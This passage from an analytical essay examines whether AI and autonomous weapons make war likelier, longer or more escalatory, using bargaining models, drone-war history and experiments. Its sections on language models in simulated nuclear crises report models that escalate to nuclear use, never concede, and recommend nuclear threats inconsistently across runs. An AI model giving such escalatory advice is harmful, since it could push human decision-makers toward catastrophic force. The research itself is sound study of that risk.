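B makes A a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war. B knows p and its own cost b, but knows only that A's cost lies between 0 and C, with every value in between equally likely. Let B offer A a share of p − t, where t is the discount B demands because war would hurt A too. A fights if its cost is less than t, which has a probability of t/C. If A accepts, B keeps 1 − p + t. If A fights, B can expect 1 − p − b. B's average result is therefore

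1 − p + t(1 − t/C) − b(t/C)

Raising t gives B more if A accepts but makes A more likely to refuse. When C is greater than b, B does best with t = (C − b)/2, which gives

probability of war = t/C = (1 − b/C)/2

When C is no greater than b, B's best offer is the full p, which A always accepts. In the next table, p is again 0.6. The average range is A's average cost, C/2, plus B's cost.

| | Highest cost A might face (C) | B's cost (b) | Average range | B's offer | Probability of war |
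|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new weapons | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Only B's cost falls | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 44% |
| Both fall in proportion | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.575 | 25% |
| Only A's cost falls | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0% |

B could guarantee peace by offering 0.60, but it risks war by offering 0.50 because A will probably accept that. If new weapons reduce B's losses from war, a refusal hurts it less, so it offers even less and war becomes more likely. If they reduce A's losses, B knows that A is more willing to refuse a low offer and stops making one. The average range shrinks to 0.25 in both cases, but the probability of war rises to 44% in the first and falls to zero in the second. When both sides' losses fall by three-quarters, B has less to gain from a hard bargain and less to lose from a war, so it takes the same risk as before.

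The threshold argument is therefore most convincing when the side making demands has the machines, such as a great power issuing an ultimatum to a weak neighbour. If the neighbour had machines to protect its own soldiers, they could prevent the same war.

The result depends on the assumptions. Real governments can make more than one offer, and they may disagree about p, especially when few armies have fought with the new weapons. Such weapons could also make it harder for B to guess A's cost. Lindsay adds that many uses of military AI depend on secrecy and surprise, so a government may be unable to reveal its new strength without helping the enemy prepare. The enemy might then refuse a demand it would have accepted if it had known about that strength.

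### When a cheap threat is believable

A threat works only if the target believes it. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, start from a simple condition. A government is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by what the stake is worth to it, exceeds the cost of war:

p × v − c > 0

Suppose a strong country would win a war nine times out of ten, values what is at stake at 20 and expects losses of 30 on the same scale. Fighting would leave it 12 worse off on average, so any threat to fight would be a bluff. If machines cut its expected losses to 5, fighting would leave it 13 better off on average, and the weaker country would have good reason to take the threat seriously.

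Governments have traditionally shown that they mean a threat by taking on expense or risk. They mobilise an army, or station a small force where an enemy attack would kill its soldiers and draw their country into the war. Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons will give a strong country less need for such measures against a weak one, because everyone can see how little it would lose by attacking. They expect much less change between equally strong countries. A country whose enemy can devastate its cities still risks heavy losses in a war, however few soldiers it sends to the front.

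Lindsay sees a problem for the country making the threat. The target cannot tell whether that country sends machines because they work best or because it is unwilling to lose anyone. These views are compatible if the threat is limited. A militia may believe that a government will keep bombing it with drones and still doubt that the government would send troops if the drones failed. The militia might therefore hold out, so a threat of drone attacks could lead to a fight if it is believable but too weak to make the militia back down. Gartzke expects such conflicts to be more frequent but less decisive.

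AI could also give governments more to fight about. Lindsay's example is the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose advanced chips may make Taiwan more important to the United States. Taiwan would then be more worth fighting over, even if the cost of war stayed the same. Lindsay concludes that AI's overall effect on war is indeterminate because it can change military power, costs, demands and uncertainty all at once.

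### Whether drones make the public readier for war

It is easier to test whether risking fewer soldiers makes war less politically damaging than whether it makes war more likely. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about an imaginary conflict in which the researchers randomly varied whether the United States would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. They also varied the aim: fighting terrorists, carrying out a humanitarian intervention, restraining an aggressive country, or helping an ally facing an internal military threat.

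Participants were more willing to support starting a war if the United States would use drones, whatever the war's aim. But the increase was fairly small, comparable to the difference between men and women. Support also depended heavily on the aim and was especially strong for fighting terrorists. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics are right that drones increase support for war, but that the increase would probably not turn public opinion in favour of war under most circumstances.

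A small effect on public support for a war matters most when opinion is closely divided. If drones raised support by a hypothetical four percentage points, 48% would become a 52% majority, but 35% would rise only to 39%. Leaders may also give more weight to intense opposition than to a narrow majority, and soldiers' families are likely to be among the most intense opponents of a war that could kill their relatives.

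The experiment may understate the effect of drones on public support for a long war, because participants gave their opinions at the start, before anyone had died. In a real ground war, support may fall as the country's own casualties mount, whereas a drone campaign might never cause such casualties. The experiment may also overstate the effect of autonomous weapons on support, since its drones had human pilots and most people in opinion polls oppose machines that choose their own targets. A government that used such machines might save soldiers' lives but lose support because the public disliked the weapons.

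These results differ from those of the four-country experiment that Peace Research Center Prague summarises, in which whether the enemy was a terrorist group made no significant difference. That experiment measured support for using a particular weapon, while Walsh and Schulzke's measured support for going to war. People may have firm views about which wars are worth fighting but judge a weapon by much the same standards in any war.

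### A model of great powers and a test of Russian opinion

Public opinion is only one of the things that leaders consider. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, uses game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It identifies three ways in which autonomous weapons could make war more likely, none of them guaranteed:

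- They could improve a country's chances of winning.
- They could reduce the economic costs of war.
- They could increase the political benefits of fighting.

Only the second is directly about what a government stands to lose, and even that is more about money than lives. Azerbaijan's offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 may be an example of the first. Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed many Armenian tanks and air defences, which helped Azerbaijan win in 44 days. But nearly 3,000 Azerbaijani soldiers died. If drones made Azerbaijan's government readier to attack, it was probably because they offered a better chance of victory rather than a war without deaths.

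The political benefits of fighting could matter even more, because they could remove the puzzle that Fearon started from. If A's leader expects a short war to make him so popular that he gains from the fighting itself, A's cost in the bargaining model becomes negative. If that gain is larger than B's cost, no division of the province is better for both sides than war. Machines would make this more likely by removing the casualties that would otherwise reduce the leader's popularity.

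The dissertation concludes that each of the three mechanisms would give America's competitors a slightly stronger incentive to use force against a third country. It recommends that the United States develop technology that improves its chances of winning and makes its forces cheaper to mobilise, rather than concentrate on making the fighting itself cheaper. The aim is to convince rivals that the United States will defend the threatened country. On this view, new weapons could help prevent war, but a rival may not know whether they are meant to defend the third country or to attack the rival's own forces.

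The dissertation also tested whether robotic technology affected the Russian public's support for military intervention in a particular scenario, and found no significant effect. This counts against the strong version of the threshold argument, in which public opposition collapses once machines do the fighting. It doesn't rule out a small effect like the one Walsh and Schulzke found in the United States, and Russians may be cautious when answering questions on military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence on support, which suggests that a government might gain more support by claiming to protect people than by promising that its soldiers will be safe.

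### What American drone campaigns show

The longest record of low-risk attacks comes from the American campaign against militant groups. Sterbenz and Trager cite 568 US drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, with no casualties among the pilots. Walsh and Schulzke report that most strikes took place in Pakistan's tribal areas, with others in Yemen, Somalia, Iraq and Syria. In several of these places, the United States was not fighting a conventional war.

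Pakistan is probably the best case for the threshold argument. In September 2008 American special forces raided a village in South Waziristan. Pakistan protested angrily and such raids remained very rare, while drone strikes became much more frequent. It is hard to believe that the United States would have sent troops or crewed bombers into Pakistan hundreds of times, so many of the drone strikes seem to have been additional uses of force rather than replacements for riskier ones. But the risk of American casualties was only one obstacle to raids. Pakistan's government secretly accepted some of the drone strikes, and it could not have done the same with hundreds of visible raids.

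Other parts of the record suggest that safety for a country's own forces is not enough to lead it into a long campaign. In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two of its embassies, the United States fired cruise missiles at sites in Sudan and Afghanistan without risking pilots, but it did not keep up the attacks. Its long campaign of drone strikes began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the public wanted action and Congress had authorised force against those responsible, without limits on place or time. Armed drones could also watch a moving target for hours before attacking, which cruise missiles could not do.

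The number of drone strikes in Pakistan also fell while the technology improved. By most counts there were more than 100 in 2010 and a handful in 2016. If low risk alone determined how often a government used force, the number should have kept rising. Diplomatic pressure, tighter rules and a shortage of targets are plausible reasons for the decline.

The drone campaigns are a poor guide to wars between states. The militants could rarely shoot down the drones used against them, but these aircraft fly slowly and have few defences, so a modern air force could destroy many of them. Losing them would kill no pilots, but it would be expensive, and the attacks might achieve little. The campaigns therefore support the claim that low risk makes governments readier to carry out small, repeated attacks on people who cannot hit back at the attacker's forces, but not that it makes governments readier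 to attack a strong country.

Even for small attacks, a better test would compare similar disputes before and after governments acquired armed drones. Researchers would have to count the times leaders considered force and decided against it, which official records often don't show. They would also have to separate attacks that replaced an invasion from attacks made when the government would otherwise have done nothing.

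### Why AI might make war less likely

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, examines lower costs of aggression as one way AI could lead to war. The other five are a shift in the balance of power, a preventive attack on a rival before it grows stronger, social upheaval that leaders try to distract from with conflict abroad, accidents, and bad or overly aggressive advice from AI. Researchers have begun to study such advice by putting language models in simulated crises.

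Burdette and his colleagues think that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, and that AI may on balance strengthen stability. They argue that leaders will still generally try to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear weapons will still deter aggression, and that institutions and human oversight will reduce the risk further.

Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to doubt that cheap machines will lead great powers into war with one another, because a leader who loses no soldiers at the front could still lose his capital to a nuclear missile. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that powerful countries will attack weak ones more often, because it does not protect a militia or a small state without nuclear allies. Nobody has shown that AI affected the American decision to attack Iran in 2026, so the attack does not settle the question.

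Better information could also prevent wars. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises most of the literature on military AI for concentrating on risks and ethics and neglecting AI's potential advantages for bargaining. Governments that use algorithms to process more information are more likely to recognise both dangers and opportunities. In the calculation above, if B knew A's cost exactly, it would make the smallest offer A would accept, and there would be no war. But better information might also reveal a gap in an enemy's defences, and a government might attack before the gap closed.

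When an attack destroys a machine and kills nobody, a leader sometimes has an excuse not to fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. Casualties can provoke wars as well as discourage them, though people who make the threshold argument usually consider only the second effect. However, the United States may have been more willing to fly near Iran because the drone had no crew.

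### Rescuing people under attack

A lower threshold for force would be welcome if it led governments to stop massacres they now only watch, a possibility Walsh and Schulzke themselves raise. Fear of casualties has contributed to past failures to intervene. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and the United States became much more reluctant to join peacekeeping missions. The following April, extremists in Rwanda killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its troops. The killers went on to murder more than half a million people while most of the world did nothing to stop them.

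It is less clear that machines could have stopped them. Much of the killing took place at roadblocks and in villages, where armed men murdered their neighbours. An autonomous weapon would have had to tell the killers from people trying to defend themselves. Troops can guard a church full of refugees, search a vehicle, and arrest someone whose intentions are unclear. A drone can do none of these things, though it could have attacked the convoys and radio transmitters that helped organise the killing.

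The low risk to its pilots may have made it possible for NATO to intervene in Kosovo in 1999. After 78 days of bombing, the alliance forced Serbian troops to leave without losing anyone in combat. But during those weeks Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians from their homes, and NATO, unwilling to risk ground troops, had no soldiers there to protect them.

A government could also claim to be rescuing people to justify a war it wanted for other reasons, and weapons that put fewer of its soldiers at risk would make this easier. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiment, drones increased support for humanitarian intervention, but also for the other three kinds of war tested.

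## Whether AI systems escalate crises more than people do

A government that finds force easier to use may get into more crises, and how bad they become depends on how each side responds to the other. AI could make escalation more likely in three ways. Weapons may respond to each other too quickly for anyone to reconsider. A leader may set up an automatic system to carry out a threat, so that nobody can back down. Language models used as advisers may recommend force more readily than human advisers would.

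### Machines that respond in seconds

Much of the literature on military AI warns of "flash wars", according to CSIS. The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, partly because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused futures trading for five seconds, whereas nobody has the power to pause two armies.

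Speed does not cause escalation by itself. Suppose two fleets are exchanging fire, and each reply uses r times as much force as the attack before it. After n replies,

force = r^n × the force of the first attack

If each reply uses 1.2 times the force of the one before, ten replies raise the force about sixfold. Commanders who take a day over each reply have ten days to stop, but machines that reply in 30 seconds leave them only five minutes. If each reply instead uses 0.8 times the force of the one before, ten replies cut the force to about a tenth, and faster machines end the fighting sooner. A navy could therefore keep its defences fast and still reduce the danger by capping the force they may use without a human order, though the cap would help less if the enemy had none.

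The experimental evidence on speed is thin. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports on a wargame in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A player who made a system more autonomous as a warning therefore also gave up some of the time to reconsider.

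This was a single exploratory game, and such games depend on assumptions about how future weapons will behave. It shows how machine speed could cause escalation, but not how often it would. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially signals that they want to de-escalate. For example, a captain who turns his ship away may be offering a truce, but software that only compares sensor data with a target profile will still identify the ship as a warship.

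### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Some leaders might want to give up the power to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will win if the other driver sees him do it, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

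In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this reasoning to automated nuclear weapons. A president who threatens a nuclear strike may not carry it out, because the enemy could strike back. A computer doesn't factor in retaliation unless it is programmed to, so the enemy has more reason to believe a threat that a computer would carry out.

The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. Its Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, and the system was meant to guarantee retaliation rather than win concessions.

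Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people would react to a fully automated threat by giving British participants a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does, and keeps the final decision for himself. In another, an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, gives the detailed results.

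| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike seemed likelier if NATO defied Putin | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Participants were less willing to defy him | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| An accidental launch seemed likelier | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

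Only the first of the three groups read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Leaving this out made the two threats sound more alike, which made the test harder.

The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the strangest, because automation made them more willing to give in to a threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their own estimates when a computer was involved. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

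These results do not show that automation causes escalation, because a threat that works prevents a war. The danger is in threats that fail. Suppose the enemy defies a threat 60% of the time, and a leader who still has a choice carries it out in one of every ten such cases. The overall risk of a nuclear strike is then 6%. Now suppose automation reduces defiance to 51%, matching the nine-point difference among the politicians, but the system launches in nine of every ten cases of defiance. The risk rises to 46%. Defiance would have to fall below 7% for the automated threat to be as safe as the human one. The other percentages are invented, but the example shows why a small drop in defiance does not make up for losing the ability to stop.

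An automatic launcher could also start a war because of a false alarm, with no one like Petrov on duty to doubt it. The threat works only if the enemy knows that the system is switched on. In the experiment's scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was. A real government would have to prove this without showing the enemy how to disable the system.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

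Machines can also make it easier for leaders to hold back. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through crises in which an adversary shot down one of their side's drones or crewed aircraft. Players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint", and it fits President Trump's decision in 2019 to cancel a retaliatory strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone.

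Lin-Greenberg's games are better evidence than RAND's of how people respond to losing a machine, because he compared groups whose situations differed mainly in whether anyone had been aboard. But they do not contradict RAND's finding about speed, because his players had time to decide what to do after the loss. If other drones nearby had been permitted to return fire, the escalation could have begun before the players met. His aircraft were also remotely piloted, so the restraint came from the absence of a crew, not from handing any decision to a machine.

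An adversary who expects only mild retaliation for shooting down drones may shoot down more of them. RAND's game similarly suggested that crewed systems may be better at deterring an enemy. The danger to the crew makes an attack more serious for both sides.

### Language models in charge of nuclear powers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models could still influence those decisions through the assessments and options that officials receive. A model that tends to recommend force might therefore affect the decision even if it never controls a weapon.

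In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

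Each model chose its action before seeing the other's. If each predicted an attack by the other, both might escalate, even though either would have held back if it had seen the other's choice. Payne wanted this uncertainty because real leaders also have to guess what their rivals will do.

He also added accidents. Once a model reached the level of nuclear signalling, each of its actions had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

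Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could continue for up to 40 turns.

| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

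At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the fighting area, unlike strategic attacks on the enemy's homeland and cities. The figure may slightly overstate how often the models used tactical weapons, because the category also includes two higher steps that only threaten an attack. Most of these games stopped short of all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made a less extreme choice more severe. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which the instructions warned of an imminent enemy strike.

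No model chose any of the eight actions that involved making a concession or withdrawing from its own positions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of all actions. Nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent reduced its level of force after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

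Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used or threatened far more force and won 75% of its games when there was one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. One scenario included a warning that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

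Recognising a risk did not always lead to caution either. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn.

The rules and scenarios gave a player who wanted to win good reasons to escalate and almost none to concede. Whichever side chose the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in force was larger. Threats of strategic attack earned much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Players were also warned that backing down would lose them their allies or encourage other challengers. The games are reasonable evidence that these models would pursue a goal through simulated nuclear war when the game rewarded it, but much weaker evidence that they would recommend nuclear war to a government whose main aim was to avoid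 one.

### Asking for a single recommendation

Models look far more cautious in the test by Jensen and colleagues. It uses 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing the countries involved and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

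In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

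Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain all of the gap in results. Several features of the tests probably contributed to it.

| | Payne's games | The benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | About 16 turns in an average game | One for each question |
| Opponent | Another model, which may escalate in return | None that responds |
| Reward for escalation | Territory | None |
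| Countries | Fictional | Real |
| What the main figure counts | Games that reached a level at least once | Individual answers |

The last row matters more than it may seem. If a model has a probability q of using a nuclear weapon in any one decision, the chance that it happens at least once in n decisions is

1 − (1 − q)^n

An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, slightly above the highest rate in the benchmark, at least one strike would occur in 47% of games. A choice that is rare in single answers can therefore become common over a long crisis. But matching the 95% in Payne's study would take a chance of about 9% per decision, so repetition alone does not explain the result. The calculation also treats decisions as independent, whereas in a real game one nuclear strike makes the next more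 likely. The remaining gap probably comes from the reward for escalation and from opponents that kept raising the stakes.

The models in the benchmark also often changed their answers between runs, which is another reason for concern. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once might get a recommendation to make a nuclear threat without learning that the model usually advised something milder.

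The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference could reflect real policies, since certain states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and suggested a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. This raised the share of nuclear choices by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no clear change for the other models. Jensen and colleagues cite another experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

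### Whether human players are more careful

Neither study put people through the same test, so neither can show that models escalate more than people do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

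This is the best direct evidence that models are more warlike than experts, but the game had no nuclear options and the models are now several generations old. Developers have also replaced the models in Payne's study. The benchmark appeared six months after his paper and covers more models, but it also tested GPT-5.2 rather than its successors. The figures for particular models are therefore a poor guide to the systems officials might consult today.

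People sometimes escalate in wargames too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues whose players included military officers and government officials. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. That is well below the rate in Payne's games, but Schneider's players were not in a long contest that rewarded escalation, so the percentages are not comparable.

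In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. No model in Payne's games made a concession like these. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained both men, though he also considers whether the world has just been lucky. Human players have no cities to lose in a game either, so comparing models with them would be fairer than comparing models with real leaders.

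Settling the matter would take an experiment in which experts, current models, and experts advised by those models all played Payne's game. The advised experts would be the most informative group, because governments say that people will make the decision. A general may reject aggressive advice, just as the West Point cadets rejected much of the AI advice they received, including good advice. But he may also use it to support what he already wanted to do.

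### Weapons that do not reason in language

These tests all concern language models, which many autonomous weapons do not need. A simple drone may only compare its camera images with a target profile. It has no representation of allies, deadlines or a country's reputation, so a language model's tendency to make nuclear threats is no evidence about what the drone will do. The drone's owner decides how much force it may use and when, and the main risks come from its speed and its errors.

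Some air defences have already made errors that could have caused a crisis. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. Britain, an ally, treated the shooting as an accident, but an adversary might have taken it for a deliberate attack.

Even then, escalation would not have been certain. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States and Iran did not fight a wider war. The two governments had time to decide how to respond, which they might not have had if weapons on both sides had been set to return fire on their own.

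## Whether wars fought by machines are harder to end

Critics fear that a government fighting with machines will be in less of a hurry to end a war, because it loses equipment instead of people. Salinas expects such a government to keep public support for longer, especially in small wars, since people are unlikely to protest to bring "our machines" home. Whether that would prolong wars depends on what makes governments stop fighting.

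### How wars end

Some wars end because one side can no longer fight, but about two-thirds of the wars between states in the past two centuries ended by negotiated agreement, according to Eric Min's *Words of War*.

According to bargaining theory, a war can start because each side has information the other lacks, and fighting reveals some of it. Both sides learn from battles which army is stronger, and a government that fights on after heavy losses shows its resolve. Once the two sides expect roughly the same result from more fighting, they can find terms that both prefer to continuing the war. Mounting losses give them another reason to accept those terms.

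Each side also needs some confidence that the enemy will keep the agreement. That confidence may come from the enemy's exhaustion or from an outside power's promise to enforce the terms. Without it, a war can go on until one side is ruined. *Words of War* gives the example of the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, in which Paraguay's enemies did not trust President Francisco Solano López to honour any settlement. They never negotiated with him, and the war ended only when he died in battle.

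The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 ended in the more usual way. Tsar Nicholas II kept hoping for victory despite a long series of defeats. Japan won at Mukden, in Manchuria, where the two armies suffered more than 150,000 casualties between them, and then destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. By June 1905 the tsar had quietly decided to negotiate. *Words of War* recounts that the delegates reached a settlement within a month. Although Japan was winning, it dropped its demand for an indemnity, partly because it was running out of money to continue the war.

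### When talks start and when they succeed

Min, a political scientist, compiled daily records of battles and negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The warring governments held no talks on about 83% of the days. Governments hesitate to propose talks because the enemy may take the offer as a sign of weakness and fight harder. Only about a quarter of the 189 periods of talks ended the war.

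*Words of War* compares wars before and after 1945. For each day, Min scored how one-sided the battles of the previous 60 days had been. The last two rows of the table show the effect of a one-point rise in that score.

| | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| War-days with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks that outsiders brought about | 27 of 116 | 49 of 73 |
| Chance that talks start | 15% higher | No clear effect |
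| Chance that talks produce a settlement | 27% higher | More than doubled |

After 1945, international organisations, laws and norms put more pressure on governments to negotiate. In a talk reported by UCLA, Min called them "a sort of peace lobby". This pressure made it easier for governments to negotiate without looking weak, but also easier to negotiate insincerely. A government can use talks to rearm, or to blame the enemy when the talks fail. During the Falklands War of 1982, outsiders arranged two rounds of fruitless diplomacy while British forces sailed south.

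Talks that the two sides began themselves multiplied the chance of the war ending by about 12, compared with about 3 for talks that outsiders brought about. Part of this gap may arise because governments that ask for talks are already close to settling. Min found that half of the 151 mediation attempts after 1945 came in the first third of the war, which makes it less likely that the gap arises because mediators choose the most hopeless wars.

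Min found that a clear trend on the battlefield predicts talks better than a stalemate does. This challenges I. William Zartman's theory that enemies become ready to negotiate when they are stuck in a stalemate that hurts both. If Min is right, machines could shorten a war by giving one side a quick and obvious advantage, or lengthen it by producing a deadlock, regardless of how many soldiers they saved.

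### What a battle between robots would prove

Gartzke predicts more frequent but less decisive conflicts because, when two robot armies fight, both governments learn which army is better but much less about how much either government would sacrifice to win. He writes mainly about remotely piloted vehicles, but his argument depends on the absence of soldiers, so it also applies to autonomous weapons.

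Suppose A and B are fighting over a province, and B does not know whether A would give up after losing 1,000 soldiers or only after losing 50,000. B can rule out the lower figure if A fights on after losing 5,000 soldiers, but not if A has lost 5,000 drones instead. B may even suspect that A joined the war only because its own people were not at risk, and would withdraw as soon as some of them died.

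In Gartzke's account, this gives a weaker enemy a reason to hold out, avoiding large battles it would lose and waiting for the stronger side to tire. Rivals of similar strength may skirmish with unmanned craft almost continuously, because neither side risks or proves much by doing so. He also thinks that patrol robots could make it cheaper to occupy foreign territory, which would remove one of the reasons occupiers leave.

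A government can show resolve without losing soldiers, though. It can raise taxes, accept sanctions or keep fighting for years, and Gartzke concedes that losing robots reveals some resolve if they are valuable to their owner. The record of air power is also mixed. In 1991 more than five weeks of bombing did not get Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait, although he offered to withdraw on conditions the United States rejected. A ground offensive then drove his troops out. But Serbia gave up Kosovo in 1999 to an alliance that had lost nobody in combat. NATO's growing readiness to consider an invasion and Russia's refusal to rescue Serbia may have influenced that decision.

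Battles between robots may also be a worse guide to strength than Gartzke assumes. An army that loses because the enemy jammed its drones may expect new software to fix the problem within weeks. Its government could then treat a crushing defeat as a temporary setback, whereas the tsar could not replace his fleet in time to change the result of the war.

### Whether losing machines can exhaust a country

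A country can run out of machines as well as soldiers. If it has a stock of S machines, loses L each month and builds P, and if L is greater than P, then

months until the stock runs out = S / (L − P)

The table is for an imaginary army that has 100,000 drones and loses 50,000 a month.

| Drones built each month | Months until the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 10 |
| 45,000 | 20 |
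| 50,000 | Never |

When a country builds machines almost as fast as it loses them, a small increase in output can prolong the war by many months. The outcome depends on money, parts and factories, which is why Gartzke expects the winner of a robot battle to attack the loser's industry. Otherwise the loser can build another army and fight again. This ability to rebuild also makes a settlement harder to enforce. A country that has lost only drones could perhaps replace them within a year, far sooner than it could replace a generation of young men. Inspectors could watch its factories, but drones contain many of the same parts as civilian electronics.

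Governments could still show restraint if their machines are expensive. Gartzke points out that in the First World War, Britain and Germany mostly kept their battle fleets in port because they were too valuable to risk. Japan's shortage of money in 1905 made it more willing to settle even though it was winning. The danger that a war never becomes too expensive to continue is therefore greatest when the machines are cheap and the governments are rich.

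The American war in Afghanistan suggests that a rich country can keep fighting for a long time when few of its own soldiers die. Nearly 500 American troops died there in 2010. From 2015 to 2020 fewer than 30 died each year, and the United States still did not leave until 2021. But Afghan soldiers and police, rather than machines, had taken over most of the danger. President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 of them had died since 2014. Low American losses probably made it easier to stay, but the United States eventually left because two presidents in a row concluded that it had little chance of winning.

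### Attacks on civilians

Gartzke predicts that fighting with machines will lead armies to attack civilians. Destroying a robot does its owner little harm, so a fighter with no soldiers to attack must attack other people or accept defeat. Gartzke expects weaker groups to turn to terrorism against the population, leaders and allies of the country that sent the machines. When both sides have robots, the winner of the robot battle faces a similar problem, because the loser can still refuse to give in. He cites the Second World War as a precedent. Britain and the United States entered it hoping that precise bombing would spare them the losses of trench warfare, but when their crews could not hit precise targets, the two countries bombed cities.

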